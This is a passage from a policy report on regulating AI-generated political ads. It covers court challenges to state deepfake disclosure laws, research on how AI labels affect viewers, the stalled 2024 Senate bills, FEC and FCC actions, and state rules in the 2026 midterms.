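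California asked the judge to review the label rule under the more lenient test used for campaign finance disclosures. He refused, partly because satirists do creative work and partly because he read the precedents as requiring strict scrutiny for any rule that compels political speech. The required lettering was so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos, and he wrote that a compulsory notice on a parody "would kill the joke". He added that it made little sense to label only satire when more harmful fakes would go unlabelled. This suggests that a general labelling rule would avoid that last problem, though he did not say it would be constitutional.

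A second California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. The same court blocked it on different grounds in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025). The court ruled that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The ruling therefore has little bearing on labels that advertisers must add themselves.

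Hawaii's law also combined a ban with a label. Anyone could distribute a deceptive fake if it carried a disclaimer. The disclaimer had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters as large as the largest other text, and cite the original sources of any edited footage, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Judge Shanlyn Park struck down the law in January 2026. She applied strict scrutiny to the label as well as the ban, and found that the state could have answered fakes with accurate information or taught voters to recognize them. She also found the law too vague, because speakers had to guess whether a fake risked harming a candidate or changing votes. Hawaii settled in May and paid more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a page by ADF, the legal group that represented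 the plaintiffs.

The case closest to the disclaimer bill comes from Montana, because it involved a political committee's campaign material rather than a comedian's videos. The committee, Accountability in State Government, sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under a 2025 state law. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the law as requiring disclaimers, within 60 days of an election, on AI-generated depictions meant to injure a candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise deceive voters. On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing the law while the case continues, but only against the committee and its treasurer, who are the plaintiffs. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*,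 she found that the law discriminated by viewpoint and was not narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny.

Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes remains in force because its challengers have lost on procedural grounds. In February 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who sued 16 months after the law passed, had waited too long to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The trial judge found that the other plaintiff, Kohls, could not challenge the ban because it did not cover his videos, which he had labelled as parody, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. The social media company X also lost an early attempt to block the law because it lacked standing, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*.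 No judge in these cases has decided whether the ban is constitutional.

The disclaimer bill would have avoided some of the faults that judges found in the state laws. It covered only paid communications, applied equally to flattering and hostile ads, and did not require anyone to predict whether an ad would harm a candidate. But it had no exemption for satire. Klobuchar presented this as an advantage at the markup, saying that voters would at least know when a satirical ad used AI. After the California ruling, the lack of an exemption looks more like a weakness, at least where a satirist pays to promote a video.

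The length of the notice could also have caused legal trouble. The California judge cited an appeals court decision that rejected a compulsory warning covering 20 percent of an advertisement. The spoken notice in the disclaimer bill's safe harbor would have taken up about 13 percent of a 30-second ad but 40 percent of a 10-second one.

The bill would have had a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge under exacting scrutiny. It would probably have failed under strict scrutiny, because it required labels on AI images that deceive nobody, which a narrower law could have left out. California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit, whose appeals court held in 2024 that even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. Courts in other circuits do not have to follow that decision.

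### What labels do to viewers

Labels are worth requiring only if they inform voters, and the 2023 hearing produced no evidence about whether they would. In 2024 Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, and fellow researchers Shelby Lake, Allison Lazard and Amanda Reid showed more than 1,000 people political ads for fictional candidates, some with an AI disclaimer and some without. Viewers rated a candidate as less trustworthy and less appealing when the ad carried a label, Engadget reported in *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. The effect was small but statistically significant.

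The penalty was about the same whether the ad used AI deceptively or harmlessly, and it hurt candidates who ran attack ads more than the people they attacked. In a Washington Post interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, Brennen said viewers rated the target of an attack as more trustworthy than the candidate who made it. Participants from both parties still wanted labels on any ad that used AI, even harmlessly, though they may use that information unfairly.

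The political consultants' trade association, whose members make these ads and prefer not to label them, found a similar penalty. *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns and Elections, reports that the association's foundation made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, one without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Different viewers saw each version with or without a notice that AI had "manipulated or generated" the ad, and recorded their reactions moment by moment. Approval fell sharply when the notice appeared, even on the version without AI. The article gives neither the sample size nor the size of the drop, so the study is better evidence that a penalty exists than of how large it is.

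The same study suggests that lettering size matters a great deal. Many viewers missed the notice in small type, while larger type reduced their trust. Brennen said in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026) that voters typically do not notice disclaimers in ads. A notice that met the disclaimer bill's safe harbor, with large letters on screen throughout and a spoken statement, would have been much harder to miss. It would have informed more people and probably penalized harmless ads more.

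Noticing a label does not necessarily make people resist the message. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans written arguments about public policies and varied whether a label attributed them to AI or to a person. Of those who saw either label, 94.6 percent believed it, but the study found no significant change in how far the arguments moved people's opinions. This does not contradict the New York University result, because an argument about policy can be just as good whoever wrote it, while an AI label on a campaign ad may make viewers think worse of the candidate who used AI.

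Neither experiment tested the case that worried Congress most, a convincing fake of a real politician. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) offers some indirect support for labels. It found that people judged labelled content to be less accurate, though the labels had limited effects beyond that. A label should lower the perceived accuracy of a deepfake, but the same effect could mislead people about a real photograph with an AI-generated background.

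Labels can also help only if campaigns use them, and the evidence from campaigns is discouraging. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software on the websites, X posts and emails of candidates in federal, state and local races from 2023 to 2025, starting from a list of 12,977 names. Detectable AI content increased over the period, and campaigns often did not disclose it. Overall, candidates in states that restricted deceptive AI content or required labels on it did not produce measurably less AI content than others, although those in federal races produced modestly less.

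The result is less damning than it may sound because most state laws cover only deceptive content, so many of these campaigns had no duty to disclose anything. The study also counted AI-written text, which the disclaimer bill would not have covered, and detection software makes mistakes. Gueorguieva and colleagues also found that challengers used significantly more AI content than incumbents. If that holds for images and video in paid ads, the loss of trust caused by labels would fall mostly on challengers. Czerniawski and Blackburn had also feared that the bill would burden challengers, but because of the cost of airtime.

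## Why neither bill passed, and what has happened since

After the markup, all three bills went onto the Senate calendar, and Majority Leader Schumer could decide whether to bring them up. On June 27, 2024, 53 organizations wrote to him and Minority Leader McConnell, asking for a quick floor vote on each bill, before the fall elections if possible. The AFL-CIO, the NAACP, Common Cause and the League of Women Voters were among those that signed the letter, Public Citizen's *50+ Groups Sign Letter Urging Senate Leadership to Act on Deepfakes*. The groups argued that nearly 20 states had already acted but federal elections remained unprotected. Most signers were labor, civil rights, religious and government reform groups, which probably had little influence over the Republicans whose votes the bills needed. McConnell had already opposed the disclaimer bill and the deepfake ban.

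### The exchange of July 31, 2024

With no vote scheduled, Klobuchar went to the Senate floor on July 31 and asked for unanimous consent to pass the deepfake ban and then the disclaimer bill. Fischer objected to both. According to the Congressional Record (2024), she said the ban recycled parts of the For the People Act, a broad Democratic bill on voting and campaign finance, and used vague terms that would chill protected speech.

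In arguing for the disclaimer bill, Klobuchar relied heavily on the example of eight states that had passed disclaimer laws, including Florida, where Ron DeSantis was governor, and Utah, where the vote was unanimous. She doubted that her colleagues would call those laws unconstitutional. Some technology companies had their own labeling policies, but she wanted one consistent standard.

Fischer replied that the bill echoed the Honest Ads Act and the DISCLOSE Act, which in her view had failed because they put new burdens on speech. She argued that adding a definition of AI to "these partisan bills" did not fix that, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024). The Honest Ads Act, another Klobuchar bill, would have extended the disclosure rules for broadcast political ads to the internet. The comparison is reasonable because the disclaimer bill would also have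 regulated some online ads for the first time, although the Honest Ads Act had Republican co-sponsors too. The DISCLOSE Act is a weaker match because its main purpose was to make outside groups reveal their large donors, which the disclaimer bill did not require of advertisers.

Klobuchar's main example was a video Elon Musk had posted the previous weekend, which used a copy of Kamala Harris's voice to say things she had never said. Klobuchar accepted that the video was a parody and that the deepfake ban would not cover it, but she said it should have carried a disclaimer, which even the rules of Musk's own platform, X, required.

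But her bill probably would not have required one. She was asking the Senate to pass the committee's version, which applied only when someone paid to finance the communication. Musk posted the video on a platform he owned, and there is no indication that anyone paid to promote it. Christopher Kohls, who made the video and later challenged California's law, might have had to label it if the FEC had counted his production costs as such a payment. The version Klobuchar introduced in March was not limited to paid communications and would have covered Musk's post more clearly.

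After Fischer objected, Klobuchar called AI in elections a "hair-on-fire moment" and said she hoped to return to the subject in the fall. Earlier in the debate, she had said that she and Fischer might still agree on disclaimers, even if they did not agree on a ban. They did not reach an agreement that brought the bill to a vote.

### Why the bills stalled

The disclaimer bill stalled in the Senate because Fischer blocked the quick route to passage and Schumer never scheduled a vote under the slower procedure. In the House, Morelle's version went to the Committee on House Administration, and POPVOX's *H.R. 8668 AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* lists no later step. The bills expired when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

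Schumer never gave the bill floor time, and his reasons have to be inferred. He had supported it at the markup, so he was probably not opposed to it. But no Republican had voted for it in committee, and it would have needed at least nine on the floor. The House was also an obstacle. Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* noted that congressional Republicans, often led by Speaker Mike Johnson, had strongly opposed the Biden administration's efforts to restrict political disinformation. The bill could have taken up several days in the Senate and would probably still have failed. If it had passed there, it would very likely have failed in the House.

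The guidance bill's failure is harder to explain, because the committee approved it 11-0 and Fischer herself voted for it. Klobuchar did not call it up on July 31. It is unclear whether she or Collins sought consent for it on another day or tried to attach it to a larger bill, such as a spending package. Neither senator seems to have explained publicly why it went no further.

The bill may have stalled for several reasons. The committee's 11-0 vote left 89 senators who had not taken a position, and any one of them could have blocked unanimous consent. The bill also had organized opposition, since Americans for Prosperity had urged the committee to stop it along with the others. It became less urgent as the election approached, because the EAC would have had 60 days to write the guidelines and was already publishing some advice. None of this would have prevented the Senate from passing the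 bill after the election, when the study of AI in the 2024 campaign would still have been useful. The bill may have been too small for anyone to spend much effort on.

### What federal agencies did without a new law

In September 2024, after receiving more than 2,000 public comments, the FEC answered the reformers who had asked it to declare that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covered AI fakes. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the commissioners voted not to write a new regulation and instead adopted an interpretive rule, which sets out how an agency reads existing law. The commission called the ban "technology neutral", meaning that it applies to a fake made with AI just as it would to a forged letter.

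The FEC adopted its interpretive rule 5-1, with the Democrat Ellen Weintraub opposed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024). Two other Democrats, Lindenbaum and Broussard, called the rule an "important and bipartisan step" in *Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*. But the rule changed little, since by its own terms it binds neither the commission nor the public and creates no new duties. It does not require labels, and the underlying ban still applies only to candidates and their agents.

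The rule also leaves out many deepfakes that candidates make themselves. Bloomberg Law described it as covering ads that look or sound as though an opponent had authorized them. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* reports that Public Citizen had cited the DeSantis campaign's pictures of Trump hugging Fauci as a reason to act. But viewers were unlikely to think that Trump's campaign had released those pictures, so the ban might not apply to them even under the FEC's reading.

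Seven months later the FEC lost its quorum. President Trump did not nominate replacements until February 2026, when he chose Republicans Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, and the Senate Rules Committee did not hold a hearing on them until November. On December 7, 2026, the Senate was about to vote on them in a group of more than 100 nominees (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). By then the commission had lacked a quorum for 19 months, the longest lapse in its history.

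Confirming them would give the FEC two Republicans and two Democrats. Because every official action takes four votes, any one commissioner could then block an action. The agency would also return to work with fewer experienced staff. It estimated that it had lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in the 2026 fiscal year.

The FCC came closer to a labeling rule, voting 3-2 along party lines in July 2024 to propose one for broadcasters. According to the law firm Pillsbury, radio and television stations would have had to ask each political advertiser whether an ad contained AI-generated content. If it did, they would have had to air a disclosure immediately before or during the ad and note it in their public records. The proposal covered ads about issues as well as candidates, but not online ads, which the disclaimer bill would have covered.

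Brendan Carr, the FCC's senior Republican, opposed the agency's AI proposal. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024), he linked it to a request from the Democratic National Committee and objected to new controls on political speech so soon before an election. The FEC's Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, also condemned the proposal, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Approves AI Political Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote* (2024). The comment period ran until October 11, which left too little time for a rule before the election. Trump then won and made Carr chairman. By March 2026, Carr's "Delete, Delete, Delete" campaign had removed about 1,274 FCC rule provisions. The FCC has not adopted the AI proposal, though it is unclear whether the agency has formally withdrawn it.

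The EAC did the most, within its usual advisory role. In March 2026 it published *AI in Action*, a short guide based on the experience of local election offices that had used AI to draft a year of social media posts, assign poll workers to shifts, forecast turnout, write up minutes of meetings and turn manuals into training exercises. The guide also describes mistakes, including a transcription tool that inserted inappropriate words nobody had spoken. The EAC advises offices to have a person check everything and to start with low-risk tasks, not with legal determinations or critical processes.

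The guidance bill would have required guidelines on four subjects, and the guide deals well with only one of them, the risks and benefits of using AI in election work. On cybersecurity, it tells staff not to put voters' personal information or internal security plans into AI tools, but it does not discuss attackers who use AI, which the EAC's April 2024 security guide covers. On accurate election information, it tells offices to verify the dates and legal requirements in their own AI-written material, but it does not explain what to do when someone else's chatbot misinforms voters. It does not address the fourth subject, AI-generated disinformation.

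The guidance bill called for guidelines for election offices, so it could not have made technology companies fix the wrong chatbot answers that Steve Simon complained about at the 2023 hearing. But the guidelines might have helped officials find and report wrong answers, or publish voting rules in a form that chatbots are less likely to get wrong.

### State laws in the 2026 midterms

With no federal rule, the states became the main regulators of AI in political ads. Klobuchar counted 18 states with such laws in July 2024. By August 2026, 29 had laws in effect, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), and courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's. Public Citizen counted 31 that July, probably including the two blocked laws. Most of the laws require disclosure rather than banning anything.

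These laws had much more to regulate in the midterms than they would have had in the 2024 election. In early October, the political scientists Ridout and Franz (2026) reported that they had tracked $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads. Later that month, Rogelberg (2026) put the total at $137 million and said campaigns had spent almost nothing on such ads in the previous cycle. More than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

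Many of those unlabeled videos were probably legal. *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) reported that AI ads ran in Kansas's US Senate race and in a Missouri House race, and that neither state requires disclosure. Elsewhere, many restrictions begin only 60 or 90 days before an election, according to FiftyPlusOne, so a campaign can run an unlabeled ad in the spring. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reported that many of the laws also apply only to campaigns, not to people who make or share videos on social media.

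Enforcement also varies. In most states, a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for it, but in a few, such as Maryland, only the state can act, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Penalties range from small fines to prison. In Oregon, the secretary of state opened an investigation into a video in which Jonathan Lockwood, a former congressional candidate, showed his rivals in outlandish AI-generated scenes. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes the case as a test of the state's disclosure rule.

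Campaigns did not always label AI-generated content, even where a law required it. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, Associated Press, 2026) describes a 43-second ad by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York. In the ad, AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, stroll through a park while a voice calls Hochul a "political delusion pill". Small text shows that Blakeman's campaign paid for the ad, but the ad doesn't mention AI, although New York law requires disclosure. The state Democratic Party filed a complaint with the Board of Elections in August.

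It is not certain that Blakeman broke the law. New York requires disclosure for "materially deceptive media" but exempts parody and satire, and Blakeman told a local station that people "like satire", according to 404 Media. Newsday found that many of his other AI ads carried a notice at the end. The state's enforcement office did not answer the newspaper's questions about whether it had investigated any violations.

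The disclaimer bill would not have settled this case, because it covered only federal candidates. It would have made a clearer difference in Kentucky's congressional race. One ad there, presented as satire, showed AI-generated footage of Representative Thomas Massie holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen and checking into a hotel with them. Another showed his rival, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Trump in a wartime foxhole, with no apparent disclosure. Both ads would have needed a label, because the bill did not exempt satire. The bill would have been harder to apply to Jesse Jackson Jr., a House candidate in Illinois who used AI to strengthen the voice of a supporter with vocal cords damaged by cancer. The supporter's meaning presumably did not change, but the FEC would have had to decide whether strengthening the voice was a minor edit.

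There is some evidence that the state laws had an effect. Michigan requires disclosure when campaign ads use AI, and Matthew Bierlein, a Republican state representative who co-sponsored the law, told Michigan Public (2026) that it had helped avoid something worse. One of the state's AI videos made silly puns on a candidate's name, and Bierlein said its makers could easily have shown the same people saying serious and damaging things. But he was defending his own law, and campaigns in other states, including some with no such law, also made absurd videos.

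More than 80 percent of the AI ads came from Republican campaigns or allied groups, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Klobuchar had argued in 2024 that deepfakes could hurt either party. By 2026, a federal labeling rule would have burdened mostly Republicans, which probably makes them harder to persuade to vote for one.

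### The bills in the next Congress

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and McConnell became chairman of the Rules Committee. Klobuchar reintroduced the deepfake ban that March as S. 1213. In July 2025 she reintroduced the guidance bill as S. 2346 with Collins and a new co-sponsor, Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. It kept the same four subjects and 60-day deadline. Her office cited the committee's unanimous 2024 vote in *Klobuchar, Collins & Kelly Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide AI Guidelines*, but the committee had taken no recorded action on the new bill by May 2026. The bill's July 31, 2026, deadline for the study of the 2024 elections has passed, so Congress would have to change the date before passing it.

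Morelle reintroduced the disclaimer bill later, on July 23, 2026, as the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (H.R. 9922). It went to the Committee on House Administration, as his earlier version had. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026*, the bill's main terms are the same, including the 120-day period, the limit to paid communications and fines of up to $50,000. All five co-sponsors are Democrats and there appears to be no Senate version, so the bill has lost the Republican support that Murkowski gave it in 2024.

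Four days later Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Ads Act, and Representative Ro Khanna followed with a House version. The act would expand the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, whereas the disclaimer bill would require labels. IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026) reported that the act would write AI into the ban and apply it to anyone who falsely claims to act for a candidate, not just to rival candidates and their agents. The act would also drop the requirement that the misrepresentation be damaging to the other candidate or party.

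That would extend the existing ban to independent consultants such as Steve Kramer, who arranged the New Hampshire robocall. It might do less about the typical AI ad of 2026, an attack ad that openly names its sponsor and so does not claim to come from the candidate it depicts, even if it shows that candidate doing something that never happened.

All these bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. According to *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026), Morelle told Axios in May that regulating AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority for him if Democrats won the House, and that he had already discussed his disclosure bill with people in the AI industry. Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026, so they will decide which bills its Rules Committee takes up. To pass a bill, they will still need Republican votes to overcome a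 filibuster, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
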